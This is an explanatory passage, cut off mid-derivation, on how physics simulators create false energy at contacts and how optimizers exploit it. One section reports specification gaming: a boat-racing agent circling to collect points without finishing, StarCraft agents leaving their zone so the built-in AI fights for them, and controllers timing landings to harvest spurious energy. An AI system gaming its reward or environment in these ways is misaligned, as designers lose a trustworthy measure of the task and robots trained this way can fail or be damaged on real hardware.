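# False energy from contact handling in physics simulators, and how evolved creatures and learned policies exploit it

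## Contact, time steps and energy in a rigid-body simulator

A rigid-body simulator, or physics engine, is a computer program that calculates how solid objects move, collide and come to rest. It treats each object as perfectly rigid, so no force can change the distance between two points on it. Game studios and film animators use these programs to make falling crates and collapsing walls look realistic. Roboticists use them to design robots, train their control software, and test it before it runs on hardware. Open Dynamics Engine, Bullet, PhysX and MuJoCo are among the best known.

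Contact is harder to simulate than motion through empty space. A simulator advances in small time steps, and two solid objects often end a step partly inside each other. The program then has to separate them, and the force or shift it applies can leave them with more energy than they had before the collision, even though neither a motor nor gravity supplied the extra. In an animation, this energy shows up as a twitch or a pop that most viewers never notice. It matters more when a search program tries millions of ways of moving and keeps whichever scores best, because an extra push from the floor can substantially raise a score based on speed.

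### One update of the simulator

The simulator stores a position, velocity, orientation and rate of spin for every body. Each update advances these values by a short interval called the time step, usually written h. Its length depends on the application. *Interactive Simulation of Rigid Body Dynamics in Computer Graphics*, by Bender, Erleben and Trinkle, gives 60 frames a second as a reasonable goal for games, and 1,000 updates a second for devices that let a user feel simulated forces by hand. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, a survey of the methods used in robot simulators, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) ran most of their tests with a time step of one millisecond.

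Physics engines perform the same basic steps, though in different orders. Forces from gravity, motors and joint springs don't depend on contact. For the other forces, the program needs collision detection. Comparing every pair of bodies in full detail would take too long, so, as Bender and colleagues describe, the program first encloses each body in a simple shape such as a sphere, discards pairs whose shapes don't overlap, and computes exact contact points only for the remaining pairs. From those points it calculates contact forces, or impulses (force multiplied by the time for which it acts), that should produce friction and keep the bodies from penetrating one another.

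Last comes integration, the arithmetic that turns forces into motion. A common rule is semi-implicit Euler:

new velocity = old velocity + h × force / mass

new position = old position + h × new velocity

The explicit Euler rule differs only in the second line, where it uses the old velocity. Updating the velocity first lets the program alter the new velocity to handle a collision before it moves anything and starts the loop again.

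### Why overlap is normal

The program computes nothing between one step and the next. A foot that comes down at 3 m/s moves 5 cm in a step of 1/60 s, so if it starts the step 1 cm above the floor, it ends 4 cm below it. *An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling* (Baraff, 1997) illustrates this with a falling particle that is above the floor at one step and below it at the next, with the moment of impact somewhere in between. This overlap is called interpenetration, and its depth d is the distance by which one body has entered the other. A shorter step reduces the depth in proportion. With a step of one millisecond, the same foot moves only 3 mm per step, but the computer has to perform almost 17 times as many updates.

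Baraff's remedy is to return to the last state without overlap, simulate half a step, check again, and keep halving until the program has located the impact to within some tolerance. For the foot above, locating the impact to within a tenth of a millimetre would take nine halvings, each with its own round of collision detection. This is tolerable for one particle but very slow for a pile of rubble. The method also has a problem in principle, because an ideal ball settling on the floor makes infinitely many ever shorter bounces in a finite time, and a program that treated each one in turn would never get past them. *Geometric Numerical Integration of Inequality Constrained, Nonsmooth Hamiltonian Systems* (2010) mentions Zeno's paradox for this reason. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, most modern robot simulators therefore step over collisions and accept some penetration, since removing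 it completely would require too much extra computation for collision detection.

New engines still routinely let objects overlap. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) compares a new engine with MJWarp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. In one test, arrays of cubes, cylinders, capsules and similar shapes, about 5 cm across, fall onto a flat box while the program records the penetration depth at every contact for 1,000 steps. Smaller depths count as better, and in the new engine the depth depends on the user's settings.

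Engines respond to overlap in three main ways, which they often mix. One is penalty contact, which puts a stiff spring between the bodies, usually with a damper, so that the force pushing them apart grows with the depth of the overlap. Stiff springs need small time steps, as *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) points out. Smaller steps make the simulation take longer to run.

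A constraint solver works on velocity, computing the impulse that stops the bodies from approaching any further. This alone does not remove any existing overlap. Many engines therefore add Baumgarte stabilization, which sets a target separating velocity proportional to the depth of the overlap.

Position correction moves the bodies apart directly. Some versions leave the velocity unchanged, while others recalculate it as the change in position divided by the time step, so the new velocity includes the correction. *Scene-Level Heterogeneous Physics Simulation with 3D Gaussian Splats* (2026) uses the second method for particles touching solid bodies.

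### Telling false energy from real

Any of these responses can add energy. Whether one has done so is a matter of bookkeeping over a step, or over several:

spurious energy = change in (kinetic + potential energy) − work done by motors and external forces

Potential energy here means gravitational energy plus the energy stored in springs, including the imaginary springs of penalty contact. If it excluded the imaginary springs, every ordinary bounce off a penalty floor would look like a loss of energy followed by a gain.

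Acary (2014), in *Energy conservation and dissipation properties of time-integration methods for the nonsmooth elastodynamics*, sets out the full balance for bodies that strike one another. The change in energy equals the work of external forces plus three further terms, for damping, for sustained contact and for impacts, and none of the three can be positive. Damping only removes energy. Sustained contact without friction does no work, because the contact force acts only while the surfaces stay together, and then nothing moves along the line of the force. For impacts the result depends on the coefficient of restitution e, the ratio of rebound speed to approach speed, which lies between 0 and 1. A body of mass m that hits a fixed floor at speed v loses ½m(1 − e²)v², which is nothing at e = 1 and something at any lower value. Friction against a fixed floor takes away more. (Acary counts gravity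 among the external forces and not in the potential energy. Either convention works, provided nobody counts gravity twice.)

So a stationary floor cannot make the balance positive. For example, a 1 kg hopping machine lands at 3 m/s, with 4.5 J of kinetic energy. Three time steps later it leaves the floor at 4 m/s, with 8 J, at the same height and in the same posture. Its motor did 2 J of work in between, so the balance is 8 − 4.5 − 2 = 1.5 J, all of it false energy. Even with a perfectly elastic floor and no losses in the leg, the machine could have left at no more than 3.6 m/s. The extra 1.5 J is enough to raise it another 15 cm, and if the error recurs, the machine gains this energy at every landing.

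The integration rule also introduces energy errors, which have to be accounted for before attributing an error to contact. For a body in free fall, explicit Euler adds ½mg²h² of energy at every step, where g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the time step, and semi-implicit Euler removes the same amount. For a 1 kg body and a step of 1/60 s, this is about 0.013 J per step, or 0.04 J over three steps, which is far too small to explain 1.5 J.

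A positive energy balance beyond rounding error proves that false energy entered the simulation, but a false gain can also go undetected when genuine losses elsewhere outweigh it. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube sliding across a plane, a case in which theory gives the correct energy at every moment. Their re-implementation of the contact model from RaiSim, a robot simulator, dissipated too little energy. Because the energy still fell, checking only the sign of the balance would have missed the error.

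Scenes with a known answer are therefore more informative, and they show how erratic the errors can be. *Asynchronous Variational Contact Mechanics* (2010) simulates a vertical spring with a mass at each end, bouncing on a plane, whose total energy should stay constant. When the program handled each contact with an impulse, the energy took a random walk. With a penalty layer and a strict schedule for when each force acts, the energy fluctuated slightly but did not drift. When the program ignored the schedule, the energy seemed to climb continuously. The impulse method was thus no safer than the penalty method. In *Geometric Numerical Integration of Inequality Constrained, Nonsmooth Hamiltonian Systems*, a standard collision method with a step of 0.1 s ran for 546 simulated seconds before its energy blew up, so a test of a few simulated minutes would not have revealed the problem.

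False energy can also have causes other than a missed moment of impact. Bender and colleagues note that a simple and popular way of including friction in a collision can generate energy when bodies strike at an angle. The fault lies in the formula itself, and later impact laws prevent it with an explicit condition on energy. *Stability of Extrinsic Cohesive-Zone Model with Penalty-Based Contact in Explicit Dynamic Fragmentation* (2025) deals with cracking solids, whose surfaces alternate between holding together and pushing apart. When a surface switches between the two within a time step, the simulation gains energy if the stiffness drops and loses energy if it rises.

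### Why an optimizer finds the errors

Here, an optimizer is a search process that selects behaviour by its score. One kind is artificial evolution, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes its parts as copying, variation and selection. The program keeps a population of candidates, such as sets of numbers that control a walking robot. It runs each candidate in the simulator and scores it with a fitness function, such as the distance covered before a fall. It then copies the best candidates with small random changes and repeats the cycle. Reinforcement learning is similar but has a single learner. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as trial and error for a numerical reward: an agent acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its policy, its learned rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward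 over time.

Neither procedure has any information about which parts of the simulated physics are realistic, and both run the simulator far more often than a person would. Le Lidec and colleagues estimate that training a robot policy takes billions of calls to the simulator. Suppose one landing in 100,000 sets off a false push. An engineer who watches a hundred landings will almost certainly see none. Ten million landings will contain about a hundred, and each improves the score of the candidate that made it. The next generation then descends from candidates that landed this way, so the rare landing becomes part of the normal gait.

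Selection inflates scores even when errors cancel on average. Imagine two policies that are both worth 10 points in reality, while the simulator misjudges each by one point, up or down, with equal chance and independently. The better-looking of the two scores 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, for an average of 10.5. With ten such policies the average winner scores almost 11. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the general effect simulation optimization bias. They write J(θ, ξ) for the score of a policy with parameters θ in a world with physical properties ξ, such as masses and friction, and Ĵₙ(θ) for its average over n sampled worlds. Then

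E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

where E is the average over all possible worlds and each maximum runs over θ. In words, the best score found in the samples overstates, on average, the best that any policy can truly achieve. The proof concerns uncertain properties that the samples get right on average. A fault in contact handling is worse placed, because every sampled world runs on the same engine, and varying the masses and the friction need not average the fault away.

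An absurd winner may also be the result of a poorly chosen objective rather than bad physics. Dharna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The game worked as designed, but the score was a poor measure of winning. In another of their cases, the objective was sound but the environment was faulty. Agents training for StarCraft II battles left the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought for them. Lehman and colleagues draw much the same distinction in evolution experiments, between misspecified fitness functions and what they call unintended debugging.

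Whether the objective or the environment is at fault determines whether to change the score or fix the software, though the distinction is not sharp. The StarCraft researchers changed the boundary of the environment. If they had instead penalised the agents for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have classified the case as a flawed reward. False energy from contact is a fault in the environment, because rewarding a machine for travelling far is a reasonable objective. Penalising implausible speeds in the score can also suppress it, but the fault stays in the engine, where another optimizer could exploit it.

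These contact errors matter for safety because engineers often use simulators to test controllers as well as train them. Le Lidec and colleagues observe that roboticists usually run simulated safety checks before they put a new controller on a robot. If the controller learned its behaviour in the same engine, the check reproduces the fault. A machine that clears a gap with the help of 1.5 J of false energy will also clear it in the check, then fall short on hardware. Muratore and colleagues warn that policies which exploit flawed physics can damage the robot. Flawed physics can also cause false alarms, since engineers who use an optimizer to search for failures may find accidents that could happen only in the simulator. Tracking the energy balance during the check takes little computation and would expose the false energy in the jump, but it would miss a controller that relies on a floor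 that adds no energy but absorbs too little.

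## A ball bouncing on a stiff spring floor

False energy can be calculated exactly for one ball bouncing on a spring floor. Penalty contact treats the floor as a spring that pushes only while the ball overlaps it. In *Realistic Haptic Rendering of Interacting Deformable Objects in Virtual Environments*, Duriez, Dubois and colleagues (2006) give the usual contact force as a stiffness times the penetration depth, plus a damping coefficient times the rate at which the depth changes. They call both constants arbitrary, note that programmers sometimes set the damping to zero, and warn that the method can become unstable under explicit integration. The calculation below starts without damping or gravity.

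Let x be the height of the ball above the floor, so that a negative x means overlap. The ball has mass m, the floor has stiffness k, and the contact force is −kx while x is negative and zero otherwise. In continuous time, the ball goes through half an oscillation with angular frequency ω = √(k/m) during contact. It arrives at speed v, sinks to a depth of v/ω, and leaves after a time π/ω at the same speed, so the bounce does not change its energy.

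A simulator samples this half oscillation once per time step h. The step-frequency product

θ = hω = h√(k/m)

measures how coarse the sampling is. (Muratore and colleagues use the same letter for the parameters of a policy, which have nothing to do with it.) Contact lasts about π/θ steps, which is ten steps at θ = 0.3 and three at θ = 1.

Small values of θ are more accurate, but they make the floor soft, because the greatest depth is vh/θ. With a step of 1/60 s and θ = 0.3, a foot that lands at 3 m/s sinks 17 cm into the floor. Limiting the depth to 1 cm with the same step would take θ = 5, which is far beyond what the integration rules below can handle. Shortening the step to one millisecond limits the depth to 1 cm at θ = 0.3. On the same floor, a body with a hundredth of the mass has ten times the θ, so settings that work for a torso may fail for a toe.

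### Explicit Euler adds energy at every step

Explicit Euler calculates both updates from the old values:

new v = v − hω²x

new x = x + hv

The total of kinetic and spring energy is ½m(v² + ω²x²). When the new values go into this expression, the cross terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv cancel, and what remains is

new energy = (1 + θ²) × old energy

The factor exceeds 1 both as the ball sinks into the floor and as it rebounds. At θ = 0.3 it is 1.09 per step, so over the roughly ten steps of contact the energy grows by 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4-fold. Calculating the ball's motion sample by sample gives a slightly larger increase, between 2.5-fold and 2.6-fold, depending on where the first overlapping sample falls.

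For small θ, halving h only roughly halves the energy gained per bounce. It halves θ and quarters the error per step, but doubles the number of steps in contact. The energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(πθ) per bounce, so the ball gains 37 percent at θ = 0.1 and 3 percent at θ = 0.01.

### Semi-implicit Euler gains or loses depending on timing

In semi-implicit Euler, the second line uses the new velocity:

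new x = x + h × new v

This small change removes the steady growth. As long as the ball stays in contact, the rule exactly conserves a quantity that differs slightly from the energy:

Q = v² + ω²x² − hω²xv

We can check this by substituting x₁ = x + hv₁ into the new Q, where x₁ and v₁ are the new values of x and v. Collecting terms gives v₁(v₁ + hω²x) + ω²x². The bracket equals the old v, so the new Q is v₁v + ω²x². Replacing v₁ with v − hω²x then gives the old Q.

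The conserved quantity also explains the stability limit. When θ is below 2, all the states with the same Q lie on an ellipse in a plot of velocity against position, so the motion of a ball that stays attached to the spring is bounded. Above 2 they lie on a hyperbola, and the motion grows without bound. On a floor the growth ends when the ball is thrown clear, but a single step can still add a lot of energy. For example, with a 1 kg ball, a step of 1/60 s and a stiffness of 32,400 N/m, θ is 3. The ball at rest would dent this floor by 0.3 mm. If it arrives at 3 m/s and is 5 cm deep when the simulator first detects the overlap, the spring pushes with 1,620 N for a whole step. The ball leaves at 24 m/s, and its kinetic energy has risen from 4.5 J to 288 J.

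Below the limit the errors come only from the two ends of the contact. Suppose the ball arrives at speed v and the first overlapping sample lies at depth u·v·h, where u is between 0 and 1. This u is the fraction of a step that has passed since the ball crossed the surface. No force has acted yet, so the velocity is still −v, and

Q at entry = v²[1 − θ²u(1 − u)]

On the way out, let v′ be the final speed, and let the first free sample lie w·v′·h above the floor, with w again between 0 and 1. The last update still used the spring, so Q has not changed, and

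Q at exit = v′²[1 − θ²w(1 − w)]

Setting the two equal gives the energy ratio for a bounce:

energy out / energy in = [1 − θ²u(1 − u)] / [1 − θ²w(1 − w)]

The entry term can only reduce the energy, and the exit term can only increase it. Which has the larger effect depends on u, since u also determines w. The ball's speed does not affect the comparison.

At θ = 1.2, well inside the stable range, two balls that differ only in when they cross the surface behave very differently. The table gives positions in units of vh and velocities in units of v.

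| Sample | Position, u = 1 | Velocity, u = 1 | Position, u = 0.5 | Velocity, u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First overlapping | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Next | −0.56 | +0.44 | −0.78 | −0.28 |
| First free | +0.69 | +1.25 | +0.06 | +0.84 |
| Energy out / energy in | | 1.55 | | 0.71 |

The ball with u = 1 gets its last push at a depth of 0.56. It crosses the surface less than halfway through the following step, but the program applies the push for the full step. The other ball is barely above the floor at its last sample, so it gains too little energy on the way out to offset its loss on the way in. A 1 kg ball landing at 3 m/s has 4.5 J of kinetic energy. It leaves with 7.0 J in the first case and 3.2 J in the second.

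At θ = 1 the energy ratio is exactly 1. A ball that arrives with any u takes exactly three steps to turn round and leaves with w = u, so the two terms cancel. The same happens whenever contact lasts a whole number of steps, for instance two steps at θ = √2. An engineer who tested a bouncing ball at θ = √2 would see energy conserved perfectly. If they then shortened the step a little to be safe, to θ = 1.2, a single bounce could add 55 percent. Perfect conservation in one test is therefore little evidence that energy will be conserved at nearby settings, or for a body of different mass on the same floor.

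A small θ limits the false energy gain. Neither bracket in the formula can fall below 1 − θ²/4, so each bounce can multiply the ball's energy by at most 1/(1 − θ²/4). At θ = 0.3 that is a gain of at most 2.3 percent, compared with about 150 percent for explicit Euler at the same θ.

### What random timing does, and what a controller can do

It would be natural to expect the gains and losses to cancel over many bounces. They don't, even when every u is equally likely. Semi-implicit Euler preserves area in the plot of velocity against position, including when the spring switches on and off. Balls arriving at speed v have their first overlapping samples spread over a strip of width vh, and after the bounce their first free samples are spread over a strip of width v′h. Speeds are stretched by v′/v as well. For the area to stay the same, a small range of u must turn into a range of w that is smaller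 by the factor (v/v′)², which is energy in divided by energy out. As u runs once through all its values, so does w, and therefore

average over u of (energy in / energy out) = 1

The energy drifts upward because the ratio that averages 1 is energy in divided by energy out, the inverse of the factor by which the energy grows. Suppose this ratio is 0.5 on half the bounces and 1.5 on the other half. The energy doubles when the ratio is 0.5 and falls by a third when it is 1.5, for an average gain of 33 percent. At θ = 1.2, the average gain is 6.6 percent per bounce. The average logarithm of the growth factor, which determines growth over many bounces, is also positive, and a typical ball doubles its energy in about 21 bounces.

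This assumes the timing is effectively random. When each landing depends regularly on the one before, the errors can also stay bounded for a long time.

A controller can gain energy by timing its landings. At θ = 1.2 the ball gains energy when u is below 0.25 or above 0.69. A machine that landed with u close to 1 every time would multiply its energy by 1.55 at each bounce, or 82-fold in ten, if nothing else took energy away. With random timing, the typical growth over ten bounces is 1.4-fold. Only a small adjustment is needed to change the timing. At 3 m/s and a time step of 1/60 s, the foot moves 5 cm per step, so holding it 2.5 cm higher or lower shifts u by half. Many simulators are deterministic, so a gait with a favourable u will have the same u in the next run, and an optimizer can select for it without any representation of time steps. These calculations show that such exploitation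 is possible, but showing that a particular policy does it would require recording where within each step its contacts begin.

### Dampers can add energy too

The obvious remedy is a damper, a force −cv that opposes the motion during contact. On its own, calculated from the old velocity, it gives

new v = (1 − ch/m) × v

If ch/m is below 1, the ball slows down. Between 1 and 2, its velocity changes sign and it rebounds, though a real damper could only have slowed it. Above 2, it leaves faster than it arrived. At ch/m = 2.5, for example, it leaves with 1.5 times its original speed and 2.25 times the energy. When the damper is already too strong for the time step, the usual remedy of adding more damping makes the ball leave even faster.

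Drumwright (2019), in *An Unconditionally Stable First-Order Constraint Solver for Multibody Systems*, shows both ends of the range for explicit Euler. The test is a 1 kg mass on a spring of 10⁶ N/m with a step of 10 microseconds, which makes θ only 0.01. With a damping coefficient of 1 N·s/m the oscillation grows. At 200,000, where ch/m is 2.0, it is stable, and at 210,000 it is unstable again. The eigenvalues of the update give the exact window:

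θ² < ch/m < 2 + θ²/2

Explicit Euler therefore needs some damping to offset the energy it creates, and fails if it gets too much.

Semi-implicit Euler needs no damping to be stable, but a damper calculated from the old velocity lowers the limit on θ. The stability condition becomes θ² + 2ch/m < 4, so at ch/m = 1 the limit drops from 2 to 1.41. Even a damper well within this condition may not remove all the energy added by a badly timed contact. With θ = 1.2 and u = 1 again, a damper with ch/m = 0.2 would leave the ball with 59 percent of its energy in continuous time, but in the simulation the ball leaves with 106 percent.

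Calculating the damping force from the new velocity instead removes the upper limit on the damper. Because the force is linear in the velocity, this costs just one division:

new v = (v − hω²x) / (1 + ch/m)

The factor now lies between 0 and 1 for any c, so the damper alone can never reverse the motion. The spring still imposes a stability limit, θ² < 4 + 2ch/m. Drumwright's tests of this version are consistent with the limit. With very light damping, the simulation is stable at θ = 1 and unstable at about θ = 3.2.

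Implicit Euler calculates the spring force from the new position as well. It is stable for any step size, and against a flat penalty floor it cannot add energy, even as the ball enters or leaves contact. But at every step in contact it divides the energy by 1 + θ², the same factor by which explicit Euler multiplies it. At θ = 0.3, an ideal ball loses more than half its energy in one bounce. Drumwright points out that this artificial loss is often a smaller concern than the amount of computation, since for general systems of bodies each step requires solving nonlinear equations. A policy can't gain energy from a floor that only absorbs it, though it may learn to depend on that absorption.

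### The same problem in virtual walls

Engineers who build haptic devices, which let a person feel simulated objects by hand, ran into this problem in hardware. Their standard test object is a virtual wall. A computer reads the position of a handle at intervals of T, multiplies the handle's depth inside the wall by a stiffness K, and has a motor push back with that force until the next reading. If the wall is stiff, the handle often starts to chatter while the person is holding it.

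Gillespie and Cutkosky, in *Stable User-Specific Haptic Rendering of the Virtual Wall*, trace the chatter to two "energy leaks". The first occurs because the wall holds its force constant between readings of the handle's position. While the handle moves into the wall, the last reading is always shallower than the true position, so the wall pushes too weakly. On the way out, the last reading is too deep, so the wall pushes too hard. A person who presses on the wall and lets go therefore gets back more work than they put in. The second leak comes from the delay in switching the wall on and off. The wall turns on only at the first reading inside it, when the virtual spring is already compressed, and it keeps pushing after the handle has left, until the next reading.

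To study this, Gillespie and Cutkosky simulated an undamped ball on a spring floor. The ball moved in continuous time, but the floor's force changed only at the readings. The ball had a mass of 0.356 kg, the floor had a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, and the readings came every 0.01 s, so θ was about 1.2. A weaker spring and a constant downward force represented the person's finger. The ball bounced higher and higher. Without the finger, the same arithmetic as above gives almost a fivefold gain in energy at every bounce, for any u. This is much worse than semi-implicit Euler at a similar θ, because holding the force constant between readings creates energy throughout the contact, while semi-implicit Euler introduces errors only at the start and end of contact.

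How much damping would make such a wall safe? Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems Application to haptic interfaces*, answered this with a condition for passivity, which means that nobody can ever extract more energy from a system than they have put into it. For a virtual wall made of a spring K and a virtual damper B, the condition is

b > KT/2 + B

where b is the physical damping in the device, such as friction in its bearings that grows with speed. The wall in the ball simulation would need 25 N·s/m, and it had none. Reading the position ten times as often would reduce this to 2.5. The virtual damper appears on the wrong side of the inequality: it adds to the physical damping required, because the computer must estimate velocity from past readings and applies the damping force late.

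Three decades later, in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, Roberts, Moore and Colgate properly justified a step that the original proof had not. They also derived a simpler general expression that also covers some walls with time delays. The condition is necessary and sufficient for a spring that pulls as well as pushes, but only sufficient for a one-sided wall, which may violate it and still add no energy.

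Passivity is stricter than stability, and more relevant when something is searching for free energy. A stability analysis has to assume how the person's hand behaves. Gillespie and Cutkosky report that the same wall may chatter under one person's finger and stay quiet under another's, and that people can start and sustain the chatter on purpose by pressing in certain ways. A passive wall can't supply net energy, however the hand moves. The formula doesn't apply directly to a simulator, where no physical damping acts between samples, but explicit Euler has a similar condition. The lower end of its window, ch/m > θ², is equivalent to c > kh. This minimum is twice the damping that the held force requires for the same stiffness and step.

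### How small the step has to be

Engineers need a limit smaller than θ = 2. A more accurate integration rule does not solve the problem. In *Galerkin–Ivanov transformation for nonsmooth modeling of vibro-impacts in continuous structures*, Samukham, Khaderi and Vyasarayani (2019) simulated a mass on a soft spring that repeatedly hits an obstacle. They used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta rule, which is far more accurate than either Euler rule for smooth motion, and replaced the obstacle with penalty springs 10⁵ to 10⁷ times as stiff as the soft one. Stiffer penalty springs gave more accurate results at very short steps, but the error rose as the step grew, and stiffer springs needed shorter steps. With the stiffest spring, contact lasts about a thousandth of a time unit, while one free oscillation takes more than six. The step has to be short enough for the brief contact, and the program then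 uses that step for the whole simulation.

Real contacts are rarely linear springs. A rounded body touches the floor with a growing area as it sinks in, so the contact becomes stiffer with depth. Feng (2026), in *Hidden Harmonic Structure, Universal Damping, and Stability Bounds in Nonlinear Contact Dynamics*, derives a step limit for this case by transforming position and time so that the nonlinear contact becomes an ordinary linear spring. For a contact that stiffens, the result is

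safe step = 2m × impact speed / greatest contact force

and for a linear spring it reduces to 2√(m/k), the familiar θ = 2. Feng works out the example of a 50 g ellipsoid, 3 cm long, striking a wall end-on. At 0.5 m/s the limit is 11.6 ms, and at 1.5 m/s it is 9.3 ms. The limit therefore depends on behaviour. An engineer who checks the step at the speeds of an untrained robot may find that the trained one, which lands harder, has moved closer to the edge.

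Feng presents the limit as a guarantee of stability for the whole collision, but it does not guarantee the correct energy. The linear ball at θ = 1.2 is at 60 percent of this limit and can still gain 55 percent in energy in a bounce, because the limit describes motion within the contact and the error arises at the transitions into and out of contact.

The transitions are the subject of work on cracking solids by Ghesquière-Diérickx, Molinari and Anciaux (2025), in *Stability of Extrinsic Cohesive-Zone Model with Penalty-Based Contact*. In their simulations, the stiffness of a half-broken surface depends on whether it is pulled or pressed. They use the central-difference rule, a close relative of semi-implicit Euler, and find that a switch from stiffness k₀ to k₁ between two samples at positions δ₀ and δ₁ changes the conserved quantity by

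½(k₁ − k₀)δ₀δ₁

The two positions lie on opposite sides of zero, so their product is negative. Increasing the stiffness therefore removes energy, and decreasing it adds energy. A ball landing on a floor is the special case k₀ = 0, where the expression equals the entry loss in the bounce formula.

They then let a single mass cross between the two stiffnesses 200 times. When the pressing side was ten or a hundred times as stiff as the pulling side, the energy grew without bound at time steps of 90 percent of the classical limit and above, or θ = 1.8 and above for the stiffer spring. At 80 percent and below it stayed bounded, though the orbits were visibly distorted. This agrees with the caveat about random timing, since here the springs determined when the mass crossed. A finer map of 65,536 combinations of step and stiffness ratio showed bands of stable and unstable settings, some unstable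 below the limit and some stable above it. Ghesquière-Diérickx and colleagues explain that a general rule for such a switching system is impractical to compute. They suggest staying below about 20 percent of the limit, though the boundary may shift for other systems or starting states. For a single contact spring, that means θ below 0.4. A ball at θ = 0.4 with u = 1 still gains 2.6 percent per bounce.

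Their full simulation, an alumina plate that bursts into about 200 fragments, ran at 40 percent of the limit. The total energy kept climbing after the plate had broken up, and the false energy went on breaking fragments that should have stayed whole. To confirm the cause, they repeated the run with the same time step but made the pressing stiffness follow the pulling stiffness, so that the stiffness did not jump at the transition. The drift disappeared, but damaged surfaces overlapped more deeply, so they use the change to diagnose the problem and reject it as a fix.

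*The semi-explicit nonsmooth Newmark time integrator for robust unilateral contact* (Ghesquière-Diérickx, Anciaux and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compares the penalty spring with a method that computes contact impulses directly, using a damaged elastic bar that strikes a rigid wall. To predict the position of the bar's tip with acceptable accuracy, the penalty spring had to be at least 100 times as stiff as one element of the bar, which cut the stable time step to about 5 percent of what the bar alone would allow. At small steps, the relative energy error of the penalty runs levelled off between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, with larger errors for stiffer springs. The impulse method's error stayed near 10⁻¹² at every step size tested. Each impulse step took about five times as much computing, but the steps could be far longer, and the method ran about 27 times as fast as the stiffest penalty run.

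An error of 10⁻⁵ is negligible for one impact, but errors can accumulate over many contacts. A second test in the same work simulated an expanding ring breaking into pieces. With penalty contact, the number of fragments was reliable when the time step was below half the stable step, but conserving energy in long runs required less than a fifth of the stable step, and even that did not guarantee long-term stability. Training a robot policy involves far more contacts than any such test.

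Switching to impulses does not by itself prevent false energy. In *Asynchronous Variational Contact Mechanics*, one impulse method let the energy of a bouncing spring drift randomly. The different impulse method used in the bar test has been proven to conserve its own measure of energy when contact is lossless. However, Ghesquière-Diérickx and colleagues note that because this method works on velocities, small overlaps can remain after a step. Many engines remove such overlaps with correction terms, which can add energy even though the floor contains no spring.

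## A box pushed out of the floor by position correction

A constraint solver's impulses do not remove existing overlap, so most engines also push or shift the bodies apart. This correction can create false energy even when the solver handles the impact correctly. The simplest example is a box that lies motionless below the surface of the floor.

### Why overlap needs correcting

Let C be the constraint error. For a joint, it is the distance between two points that the joint should hold together. For a contact, it is the gap between the surfaces, which is negative when they overlap, so C = −d. If C and its rate of change C′ both start at zero, keeping C″ = 0 will keep C at zero in exact arithmetic. This rule is convenient because forces directly determine accelerations. However, a joint that has come 5 cm apart can also satisfy C″ = 0, so the rule doesn't correct existing errors. Baumgarte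 and Ostermeyer (1986), in *Quasi-Generalized Variables*, note that the position error grows with the square of time. A constant acceleration error of 0.001 m/s² in one direction would pull a joint 1.8 m apart in a minute.

Engines that work on velocities enforce C′ = 0 for joints and C′ ≥ 0 for contacts. A steady velocity error then makes the position error grow in proportion to time, which is slower but still ruins a stack of boxes. The solver usually handles the contacts one after another and stops after a fixed number of passes, so the boxes keep small approach speeds. If 1 mm/s remains at each contact in a tower of ten boxes, every box sinks 6 cm into whatever lies below it in a minute, and these distances add up to a 60 cm drop for the top box.

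In *A Constraint-Stabilized Time-Stepping Approach for Rigid Multibody Dynamics with Joints, Contact*, Anitescu and Hart compared simulations with and without a correction. In one test, they dropped a spinning ellipse onto a tabletop and simulated 20 seconds with a time step of 0.05 s. The overlap between the ellipse and the tabletop grew steadily without the correction but stayed within a narrow range with it. Towards the end, the overlap was more than 100 times smaller in the corrected simulation.

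### From Baumgarte's equation to a push-out velocity

In 1972 Baumgarte proposed replacing C″ = 0 with

C″ + 2αC′ + β²C = 0

where α and β are positive constants. This is the equation of a damped spring that pulls the error back to zero. Baumgarte and Ostermeyer compare it to a PD controller, which corrects a machine in proportion to its error and to the error's rate of change. When α = β, the error dies away without oscillating, over a time of about 1/β. In an exact solution C is always zero and the added terms vanish, so they act only on numerical errors.

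The constants are hard to choose. If they are too small, the drift persists, and if they are too large, the correction behaves like a stiff spring and needs very short time steps. According to the review *Stabilization of constrained mechanical systems with DAEs and invariant manifolds*, it has been unclear in practice which values make the method robust. Baumgarte and Ostermeyer also acknowledge that nobody had shown in general that the corrected solution is better in anything other than the constraint error. A correction can thus reduce C while making the energy less accurate.

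Physics engines mostly use a simpler version that acts on velocity. For bodies that overlap by a depth d, the solver requires

separating velocity ≥ βd/h

Here β is the fraction of the overlap, between 0 and 1, that the program tries to remove in one time step, not the constant in Baumgarte's equation. Hodges (2020) explains in *Game Physics* that d/h is the speed that would remove the whole overlap in one step, and that β scales it down. Erleben (2004) uses the same formula for joints and contacts in *Stable, Robust, and Versatile Multibody Dynamics Animation*.

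Each step leaves a fraction 1 − β of the error. At β = 0.2, about a third of the error remains after five steps and about a tenth after ten. In the tower of boxes, the overlap at each contact would stop growing at 0.08 mm, where the push balances the 1 mm/s that the solver does not remove.

A joint can pull as well as push, so as its error and the required speed shrink, the solver slows the two bodies until they come to rest in the right place. A contact can only push, so once a box moves outward faster than the formula requires, the solver applies no further impulse and the contact doesn't remove the extra speed.

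### A box at rest below the surface

Consider first a weightless box of mass m, at rest at depth d inside a wall. In the first step the solver gives it a speed of βd/h and therefore a kinetic energy of

½mβ²d²/h²

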